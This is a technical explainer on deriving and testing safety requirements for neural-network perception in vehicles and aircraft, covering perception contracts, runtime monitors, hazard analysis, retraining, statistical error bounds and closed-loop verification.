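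The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which is why the system needs a network to estimate it. The monitor can work without the true position here because the estimates determine the commands, and each command moves the modelled aircraft by exactly one step, so the commands determine its position. The seven states of the small assumption are the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. A real aircraft on a wet taxiway would gradually diverge from the modelled position, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

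In the braking example, such a monitor fails altogether. An estimate of "nothing within 50 metres" is correct on an empty road but causes a violation if there is a stationary car 45.5 metres ahead. A monitor that receives only the estimates can't distinguish the two cases, so it could safely permit only sequences in which the detector reports an obstacle straight away, even on an empty road. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove more generally that the fewer signals an assumption can refer to, the more sequences it has to forbid, sometimes all of them. The carmaker would have to give the monitor another source of information about the obstacle, such as a long-range radar.

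### Perception contracts

The methods so far work backwards from the controller and ignore the detector that the carmaker actually has. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, start from both ends. Their contract is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and lighting condition under consideration, the detector's estimate is in M(x).
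- Correctness: the closed loop meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

For the car at 20 m/s, a possible contract is that the estimate lies within 3 metres of the true distance. This contract is correct because the car tolerates an error of 4.0 metres. Whether it also conforms depends on measurements of the detector. If the detector sometimes overestimates the distance by 6 metres, no contract can both describe it and be correct. The range of errors in the traffic-cone study by Ghosh and colleagues has much the same form as M.

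A contract of this kind allows every error that the detector makes, but only errors that the system can tolerate. The weakest assumption is the loosest such contract, because it allows every tolerable error. The carmaker can choose a stricter one to keep some margin for a later change to the controller.

The contract has to cover every state the system can reach, or the proof doesn't apply. But finding those states seems to require the contract, because the detector's errors influence where the system goes. Li and colleagues avoid this apparent circularity by starting with a crude set that certainly contains all the reachable states. For the braking car, this could be every distance from 0 to 60 metres and every speed from 0 to 20 m/s, since a car that starts in that range and never accelerates can't leave it before hitting something. The proof then establishes the much stronger result that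 the car never comes within 2 metres of the obstacle.

#### Fitting a contract to data

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres away, on a 3-degree slope. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft has to stay within a sequence of boxes that get smaller closer to the touchdown point.

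The algorithm samples positions and lighting conditions and records the estimates. It fits one curve for the typical estimate and another for the size of the error, so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside the contract. To be confident with probability 1 − δ that the true share is at most ε below the measured one, it needs

n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

samples. With δ = 0.1% and ε = 1%, that is about 34,500.

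The algorithm then calculates every position the aircraft could reach with the estimates the contract allows. If any of these positions are outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fits a new contract. It stops when every reachable position is inside the boxes, or when it finds a combination of starting positions and lighting conditions from which the aircraft certainly leaves them.

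From one set of starting positions, the algorithm needed 12 rounds to find a range of lighting in which the calculated positions were all acceptable. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 test landings within that range and violated it in 8 of 10 landings outside it. The conditions the algorithm removed included a patch of almost normal daylight with the sun at a particular angle, where glare hid the points on the runway. The same sun angle helped in dimmer surroundings. A person listing the permitted conditions by hand would probably have missed both effects.

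The weak point is conformance, because the definition requires every estimate to be in the contract and only 92.4% of the samples were. The share was higher in the 30 test landings, at 98.6%, but about 410 of the 30,000 estimates, or 14 per landing, were still outside the contract. One landing left the set of positions calculated to be reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes. The calculation is a valid proof for a detector whose estimates are always in the contract, but at best strong evidence for the actual detector.

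In a second study, of a drone flying through a series of gates, Li and colleagues aimed for a conformance of only 70% because the drone's perception was so sensitive to conditions. They reached 72.4%. All 20 test flights within the permitted range of fog and light succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed. The contract was evidently useful for separating good conditions from bad ones, even though more than a quarter of the samples violated it.

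Li and colleagues add that all these percentages assume the aircraft will meet the same mix of situations as in the samples. A carmaker has the same problem, since a contract fitted to Californian roads in summer may not describe the detector's errors in Norway in January.

### Requirements on average performance

A supplier's data sheet is more likely to contain a detection rate than a set of acceptable estimates for every state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, derive requirements of that kind. They describe a detector by a few numbers η, such as its detection rate and field of view, and look for the safe set

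I = { η : P_fail(η) < γ }

where P_fail(η) is the probability that the system violates its requirement with such a detector, and γ is the highest acceptable probability. The simulator can be a black box, so nobody has to write the controller and vehicle as equations.

Their simplest example is a pendulum that a controller balances upright, using a camera to estimate its angle and speed of rotation. The numbers in η are the standard deviations of the two errors, and the pendulum may fail in at most 10% of runs. Simulating 10,000 runs for each of 441 combinations takes 4.4 million runs. Katz and colleagues reduce this by using earlier results to choose each new run, and by treating results for one combination as evidence about neighbouring ones, since detectors with similar errors usually have similar failure rates. After 500 runs, their method had identified most of the safe combinations.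 It counts a combination as safe only if there is at least 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the 10% limit, but after 2,000 runs it still included two that weren't safe.

The larger study concerns a camera that detects other aircraft so that a controller can avoid them. The model of the detector is a straight line, in which the chance of detecting an aircraft at a range of r metres is

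P_detect(r) = y₀ − (y₀/x₀) r, for ranges between 200 and 1,000 metres

and zero otherwise. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, for example, the detector finds 75% of aircraft at 500 metres. Katz and colleagues set the line at or below the measured rates of two real networks, so that it errs on the side of caution. In 200 simulated encounters, the models led to more near-collisions than the networks themselves, as intended.

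The third number is the width of the camera's view. The safe set contains the combinations of the three numbers that keep the rate of near-collisions below 30%. That threshold is too high for certifying an aircraft, so it is presumably meant for comparing estimation methods. With a stricter threshold, a designer could use the same calculation to decide whether a wider view makes up for weaker detection at long range.

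A requirement of this kind is easy to test, but a standard deviation, like a miss rate per frame, doesn't measure how long errors last. In the pendulum study, the errors in the two estimates are independent and average zero. Such assumptions can matter a lot for the braking car. Suppose the error in its distance estimates is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and the car may violate its requirement in at most 1% of approaches at 20 m/s from 60 metres.

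If the error stays the same throughout an approach, the car brakes too late whenever the error exceeds 4.7 metres. To keep the chance of this below 1%, σ can be at most 2.0 metres. If each frame has its own independent error, one low estimate among 22 is enough to trigger the brakes. The chance of braking too late is then below 1 in 10,000 for any value of σ, so the requirement places no limit on σ. Even a detector with very large errors passes, because the car nearly always brakes early. The limit therefore depends on how long errors last, which the carmaker would have to measure before writing σ into a contract with a supplier.

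### Starting from hazards

Most safety engineers begin with a list of what could go wrong. A common method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes its five steps. Analysts define the accidents, draw the control loop, identify unsafe control actions, look for their causes, and write a safety requirement for each.

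An action can be unsafe in four ways. For the braking car, the controller may fail to brake, brake when it shouldn't, brake too early or too late, or release the brakes too soon. Checking the formulas against these four cases shows that a minimum-distance requirement doesn't rule out needless braking. None of the mathematical methods above would reveal this gap, since they calculate the consequences of a requirement that someone has already written.

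STPA is weaker at producing numerical requirements. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply it to systems with learned components. All 31 produced requirements, and four also produced test cases. Qi and colleagues then extended the method to cover how a network is developed as well as how it is used, and tried it on an emergency braking system controlled by a learned network. Their example requirements include making the training data more varied and adjusting the rewards used in training. These are sensible instructions for a developer, but a tester can't use them to decide whether a finished detector is good enough, because they don't specify how many errors of each kind the car can tolerate.

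### Where SMIRK's numbers come from

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and its developers have published its code and entire safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains where each requirement came from, so readers can see how much of it the developers derived.

The car's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, a network uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, and some further checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can. The system is for country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian.

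The system-level requirement is that the car brakes automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis identified one hazard for each way of violating this requirement. Failing to detect a pedestrian is very likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Borg and colleagues wrote one requirement on the perception component for each hazard.

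The numbers come from elsewhere. They apply to objects less than 4 seconds from a collision:

| Requirement on the detector | Origin of the number |
|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in published guidance, which the team then tested on SMIRK |
| Misses no more than 7% within 50 m | Inspired by a 2019 paper |
| No more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Inspired by the same paper |
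| In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian missed more than once | Adapted from an earlier system for pedestrian crossings |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | Adapted from the same system |
| At least 10 images a second | A faster rate would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they reused existing figures, partly so that other researchers could compare results. They also took the 4-second figure from an earlier system, but checked it against the braking distance at different speeds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit in the table. The 4-second figure and the image rate are the only figures they relate to braking distance.

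The figures are also not quite consistent. If the network misses 7% of pedestrians, independently from image to image, then 95.8% of five-image sequences contain at most one miss, so the network meets the second requirement but fails the fourth. To meet both, it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians. If misses come in runs, the limit is lower still.

SMIRK's description doesn't include a braking rate, but we can also compare the figures with what the car from the worked example needs, given its half-second delay, 6 m/s² braking and 2-metre threshold. At 70 km/h, that car needs a report by 43 metres. The camera takes 17 images between 78 and 43 metres, and one detection is enough. If misses are independent, a 7% miss rate is far stricter than necessary, and even a detector that missed half the images would be adequate.

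The requirements are too lenient about persistent misses. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a hundred every time, and always recognised the others, would satisfy every numerical limit on misses in the table. A separate requirement, that the detector identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, covers this case but sets no numerical limit.

The limit on false positives is much tighter than the limit on misses, consistent with the hazard analysis, in which needless braking is the hazard the driver can't correct. A traffic cone that stays on a collision course for 4 seconds appears in 40 images, so even at 0.1% per image, and again assuming independence, the network has a 4% chance of mistaking it for a pedestrian at least once. SMIRK has a further check that rejects images unlike its training data, which should reduce that figure. Whether 4% would be acceptable without this check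 depends on how often the car meets such objects and how close the next car is behind it. The 0.1% limit doesn't account for either factor.

The braking doesn't seem to depend on the 50-centimetre accuracy, except perhaps for a check that the supposed pedestrian isn't floating in the air. The radar supplies the time to collision, and the network gives the braking software only a yes or no. The detector in the worked example, which does report distance, could have an error eight times as large at 20 m/s.

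A carmaker could replace the borrowed figures with derived ones by starting from the car's brakes, as Salay and colleagues did when they worked out how many misses their car could tolerate. Unlike SMIRK's 7%, the derived figures would be different for a heavier car or a slower controller.

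## What to do when collisions are found and what may be claimed when none are

When a search finds collisions, developers can retrain the network, change the controller so that it tolerates the network's errors, or correct the network's output while the car is driving. Researchers have tried all three in simulation, and most of the repaired cars still failed sometimes. A search that finds no collisions is harder to interpret, because what it shows depends on how the analyst chose the scenes.

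### Retraining the cow detector

*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* reports two attempts to improve the cow detector, which had labelled 95% of its test pictures correctly. In one of them, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia changed the loss, the penalty for mistakes that training tries to minimise. They replaced the usual loss with the hinge loss

loss = max(0, k + ŷ_wrong − ŷ_right)

where ŷ_wrong and ŷ_right are the network's confidence in the wrong and right labels, which add up to 1. A negative k makes training ignore slight mistakes and concentrate on confident ones. With k = −0.1, a picture of a cow that the network rates 45% "cow" costs nothing, while one that it rates 20% "cow" costs 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

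| k | Correct on the original test set | Correct on the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 69% | 11% |
| −0.05 | 52% | 67% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 89% |
| −0.25 | 51% | 77% |

Accuracy rose on the counterexamples but fell on the original test set. The paper calls the result very preliminary, and there are two reasons to doubt that it was an improvement.

The paper also gives the log loss, the average of −ln(confidence in the right label). A network that rates every picture 50% "cow" has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. In the last three rows of the table, the log loss is between 0.68 and 0.70 on both sets, so these networks were almost undecided about every picture. This is because the formula doesn't penalize a 50% rating when k is negative, so training doesn't push the networks beyond it. If most of the counterexamples are missed cows, a network that rates every picture just over 50% "cow"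 will get most of them right and about half of a balanced test set.

There were also very few counterexamples. In the paper, these are the test pictures that the original network got wrong, and 5% of 200 pictures is ten. The accuracies in the last column are all close to multiples of one ninth, so there were probably nine counterexamples, and an accuracy of 89% would mean eight of the nine were right.

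In the other attempt, Dreossi and colleagues added the counterexamples to the training set and trained the network again, once with each loss. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation pictures. In the simulator, the car still hit the obstacle with either version, but at a lower speed than before, because the network recognised the obstacle earlier. They conclude that retraining on some counterexamples may not eliminate them all. If they added only about nine pictures to 800, this result is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the effect of retraining on thousands.

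Lowering the impact speed can be a benefit even if the car still crashes. Suppose the car in the worked example starts at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle until the radar takes over at 30 metres, the car hits it at 12.6 m/s. If a retrained network recognises it at 40 metres, the impact speed is 6.3 m/s. Both runs violate the 2-metre requirement, but a requirement that limits impact speed might allow the slower one.

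After retraining, the developers have to replay the old collisions with the new network and then search new scenes for collisions, because retraining may have moved the errors elsewhere. Anyone who looked only at the 92% would have considered the retraining a success.

### Training the detector on what happens to the car

The hinge loss treats a missed cow the same way whether or not the car would have hit it. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) made the training signal depend on how the car drives. Their detector draws boxes around objects in a camera image, and a controller in the CARLA simulator uses the boxes to set the car's speed.

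Four rules give each drive a violation score. A collision adds the square of the car's speed, and too small a gap adds the missing metres. The other two rules penalise needless braking and slow progress on a clear road. If a wrong box leads to a violation, training replaces it with the correct box and weights that example by the violation score, so the network learns most from its harmful errors. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score for its actions, so the simulator and controller can be black boxes.

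Fan and colleagues trained three versions, each on 100 simulated drives of 10 seconds in clear weather. They tested them on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. Lower scores are better:

| Training rewarded | Collisions, clear | Total, clear | Collisions, fog | Total, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
| Following the rules | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
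| Both | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

The totals add squared speeds to metres and accelerations, so the collision columns are easier to interpret. No version avoided collisions altogether, but training on the rules alone reduced the collision score in fog by 84%, even though the network had never trained in fog. The difference in clear weather is smaller, and chance may account for some of it, because Fan and colleagues don't report how many test drives they ran or how much the scores varied.

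The detector improved mainly in the car's own lane, where the rules apply. In clear weather, the version trained on the rules recognised 84% of the objects there, compared with 54% for the version trained on correct boxes. Its accuracy for all other objects was lower, at 58% compared with 66%. That suits emergency braking, but a lane-change assistant using the same detector would be worse off.

The method assumes that the controller breaks no rule when it receives correct boxes, and Fan and colleagues prove this for their controller under stated conditions. The braking method uses the perfect detector to check the same assumption. Without that check, training would penalise the network for crashes caused by weak brakes.

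### Changing the controller instead

In their traffic-cone study, Ghosh and colleagues repaired the car by changing only the controller's settings. Data from 40 failing runs was enough to model the network's errors. According to the model, the network could miss the cones completely from more than 35.2 metres away. With the new settings, the search found no more crashes within its budget, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that finding no counterexamples does not guarantee safety.

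They also repaired a lane-keeping system, with only 11 failing runs. It steers according to

steering = p₁ × heading error + p₂ × estimated distance from the lane centre

The compass measures heading accurately, but the camera's distance estimate is unreliable when the car is far from the centre. The repair changed the settings from p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8 to p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, so the car relied mainly on its compass, and the search found no more failures. In the researchers' experience, changing the controller takes far less data than improving the perception software.

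Some errors are too large for any controller to compensate for. Suppose the network in the worked example reliably recognises a dark car only from 40 metres. At 20 m/s the braking car needs a report at 45.3 metres, so no braking rule can prevent a collision. The engineers could still limit the speed in poor light. D(v) is 40 metres at about 18.6 m/s (67 km/h), so below that speed a report at 40 metres is early enough.

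### Correcting the detector while driving

A perception contract lists the estimates the detector may give for each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses this list in reverse. Given an estimate, a program finds the true states that could have produced it and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. If an estimate of 52 metres could come from any true distance between 46 and 55 metres, the controller receives 46. With a trigger at 50 metres, the car then brakes in time even if the obstacle is at 46.

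Miao, Darir and Mitra tested this on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another vehicle and stays in its lane, rather than on emergency braking. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering programs into 54 simulated scenarios:

| Source of the readings | Safe scenarios |
|---|---|
| The simulator's exact values | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks with correction | 42 |

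Without correction, the car was safe only in clear weather. The correction rescued 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) and made the rescued drives 2.8% longer on average. The result depended heavily on the steering program, even though the networks were the same. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one program, and 12 and 6 with the other two.

The paper proves that the corrected car is safe if the states the program lists always include the true state. The proof doesn't cover the system the researchers tested, because the program's lists sometimes omitted the true state, including in the 12 scenarios that still failed. The program learned to make these lists from 5,000 pairs of true states and readings, and in separate test data they included the true state 91.2% of the time.

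This kind of correction also works better for wrong distances than for missed obstacles. As with the monitor for the braking car, the label "no car" doesn't rule out a missed car just ahead, so the program would make the car brake on every empty road.

The team can go straight back to searching images after retraining, but if it has added a correction program or changed the controller, it has to recompute the region of uncertainty first.

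### What 150 correct answers show

Suppose the developers draw 150 scenes at random from the slice between 30 and 60 metres, and the network recognises the car in every one. Let p be the share of all scenes in the slice that the network gets wrong. The chance of 150 correct answers is (1 − p)^150. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

If the network got 2% of scenes wrong, it would make no errors on 150 scenes less than 5% of the time. The developers can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the error rate. When there are no errors, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of scenes. With one error among the 150, the bound would be 3.1%.

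Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

| Upper bound on the error rate | Random scenes needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation requires independent scenes. Successive frames of one approach look almost the same, so 150 frames from seven approaches are closer to seven samples than to 150. Seven samples without a collision give an upper bound of 35%.

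The developers also have to draw new scenes after every change to the network. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with an error rate of 2%, tests each on 150 random scenes and releases the first one that makes no errors. Each version has a 4.8% chance of making no errors, so the team has a 63% chance of finding one that appears to justify the bound.

Scenes that make up 2% of the sample may make up a different share of the scenes on a road. A network that always fails in the darkest 1% of the slice has a 22% chance of passing the test, and someone who commutes on unlit roads in winter may drive in light that dim every day.

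The bound applies only to pictures that the renderer can draw, and it concerns errors in single pictures, most of which may be harmless. To make a claim about collisions, the developers have to simulate complete runs with randomly chosen starts and scenes. If 150 random runs that start in the region of uncertainty all meet the requirement, the detector causes a violation in at most about 2% of such runs. The region is 7% of the speed-distance map, so the bound is 0.14% for starts spread evenly over the whole map. Sampling the whole map would take about 2,100 runs to reach the same figure. Sampling just the region is valid only if the detector can't cause a violation in runs that start outside it, but intermittent errors can cause such violations.

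### Why the bound does not apply to lattice or Halton points

The formula (1 − p)^150 is the probability that 150 randomly chosen scenes all miss the errors. A fixed lattice or Halton sequence is not random, so repeating the test gives the same points and misses any errors between them every time. In the desert-road study, about 150 of the 1,000 lattice points fall in the slice, but the 2% bound would not have followed even if the networks had labelled all of those points correctly.

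Evenly spread points can instead rule out large blocks of scenes in which the network always fails. Dividing lateral position into 8 parts, distance into 9 and brightness into 5 gives 360 equal boxes, and each box contains one of the first 360 Halton points. Any block of scenes at least two boxes wide in each direction must contain a complete box, and therefore a sampled point. If the network gets all 360 points right, it cannot fail everywhere in a block that covers a quarter of the lateral positions, 6.7 metres of distance and 40% of the brightness range. It could still fail everywhere in a thinner block, or in scattered scenes that together make up much of the slice.

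The bound doesn't apply to an optimiser's samples either, because earlier results influence which points it samples next. But an optimiser may find failures that random samples miss. In the lane-keeping study by Ghosh and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation found a kind of failing run that never appeared in uniformly random data. A sensible procedure is to search for errors with Halton points or an optimiser, repair the errors found, and then draw a fresh random sample to estimate how much error remains.

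### Proofs with the network in the loop

A proof can cover every starting state in a region and every image that a given generator can produce from a specified range of inputs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak, attempts such a proof for the braking benchmark described earlier, in which a car with a camera and no radar approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. The car must stop before the distance reaches zero.

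A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to imitate the camera's images, replaces the camera. It generates a 32-by-32-pixel image from the distance and four numbers that vary the image's appearance. The controller network sets the braking force based on this image and the speed. Cai and colleagues combine both networks and the car's equations of motion into one function. Its inputs are the distance, the speed and the four appearance numbers, and its outputs are the distance and speed one time step later. A verifier can analyse this function because it has only six inputs.

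They divide the map into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, the verifier calculates limits on where the car can be after the next step and marks every cell within those limits as reachable. It then works backwards from the collisions to find every cell from which the car might crash, and the remaining cells are safe.

Rounding to whole cells makes this too pessimistic. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. A car that starts at the near edge of a cell therefore crosses into the next one, and the analysis has to treat that entire cell as reachable. Step by step, the car appears to creep all the way to the obstacle. Analysed one step at a time, not a single cell could be proved safe, even with the obstacle 60 metres away and the car almost stationary. Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by combining two or three steps before rounding. With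 three steps, they obtained these results for greyscale pictures:

| Controller updates per second | Cells with a simulated collision | Cells proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

Controllers that update less often cause collisions from slightly more cells but are much easier to analyse, because the car moves further between roundings. (An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 updates.) The three-step analysis took 374 hours of GPU time. For a larger controller that reads colour pictures, it took 3,609 hours and left 7.8% of the cells undecided. According to the paper, the time could grow exponentially if the analysis added to its two state variables, for example by including the speed of a moving vehicle ahead.

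Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, applied a new verifier, CLIPPER, to the 3,868 undecided cells. CLIPPER calculates limits for a set of states and, when these are too loose, splits the set and tries again. It also tracks how the states at different time steps depend on each other. It proved 1,116 more cells safe and left 2,752 undecided, in image experiments that took 120 GPU-hours in total.

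For 1,105 of those 1,116 cells, the proof didn't need to analyse the network. The benchmark car slows by about 2.5 m/s² even without a braking command, and from these cells that is enough to stop it in time. The map has roughly 3,770 such cells. The two papers together proved 3,785 cells safe at 20 updates per second, so nearly all of those are probably safe whatever the network does or, in the terms of the braking method, even with the worst possible detector. The proofs for 10 and 5 updates per second are more informative, because they include around 2,000 cells from which the car has to brake.

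The undecided cells may be safe. Cai and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs from each cell on the map, and none of the runs from the undecided cells ended in a collision.

All of these results depend on how accurately the GAN reproduces real pictures. Cai and colleagues write that "safety of the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world" (the c stands for "conditional"). If the GAN draws a car at 40 metres that looks like a real one at 30, the proof covers the wrong pictures for that distance. The proof also doesn't cover anything missing from the GAN's training pictures, or needless braking, because the modelled scenario always has an obstacle ahead.

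The proofs also cover very few of the images the GAN can generate. In the generator's published design, the four appearance numbers follow a standard normal distribution, so most of them lie between −2 and 2. Cai and colleagues restrict them to between −0.01 and 0.01 in the proofs. The chance that four numbers drawn from that distribution all fall in this range is about 4 in a billion. The proofs cover essentially one typical appearance at each distance, with tiny variations, whereas even a small random sample from the desert-road slice covers a wide range of positions and brightness.

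### Using the evidence in a safety case

A carmaker collects its evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the car is acceptably safe. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes what a safety case contains under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics. The safety case lists the hazards and a safety goal for each, traces how engineers turned the goals into requirements for individual components, and gives the test results for those requirements. In the worked example, the hazard is failing to brake for a stationary car, and the goal is to stay at least 2 metres away from it. The requirement on the detector is to report the stationary car by the time it is D(v) metres away.

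Without a specification for the detector, the argument from the system-level requirement down to the detector is incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much this matters by checking which of the software methods recommended in ISO 26262 still apply, weighting the strongly recommended ones more heavily. If a component has no specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods apply, even if engineers can understand how it works. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret how it works, as with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods. A derived requirement would therefore help mainly with testing.

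ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. A network that misses a dark car while everything works as designed comes under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. When the search finds a collision, an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one, and a successful repair makes it a known safe one. A random sample gives evidence of how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain, but only among those the renderer can draw.

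ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, the component's data and testing, the assurance argument, and monitoring after release. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a permitted miss rate for obstacle detectors. The carmaker has to choose a limit and justify it, and the calculation that works back from the brakes can be part of that justification.

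A safety case must also include an argument that its list of hazards is complete. Neither a sample without collisions nor a proof can show this, because both start from a requirement and a set of scenes that somebody has already chosen.

### Questions to ask about a tested detector

Someone who has to judge a claim that a detector was tested against a system-level requirement can ask:

1. What exactly is the requirement? Look for the distance, how it is measured, the time period, and a separate limit on needless braking.
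2. Does the simulated car have the same brakes, controller and radar as the car on sale?
3. From how many of the tested starts would the car be safe with any detector, or crash with a perfect one? Those runs show nothing about the network.
4. Did the developers try flickering detections and long runs of misses from starts outside the region?
5. What could vary in the pictures, and what stayed fixed? Has anyone compared the pictures with photographs taken at measured distances?
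6. Did the developers choose the scenes at random, from a fixed sequence or with an optimiser? An error bound needs independent random scenes, drawn after the last change to the software.
7. Did they replay each error in the closed loop, with a new picture for every frame?
8. After a repair, did they search again, or only retest the old failures?
9. If the claim is a proof, which starting states and pictures does it cover, and how many cells are undecided?
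10. How many of the simulated results, safe ones included, did they repeat with a real car?
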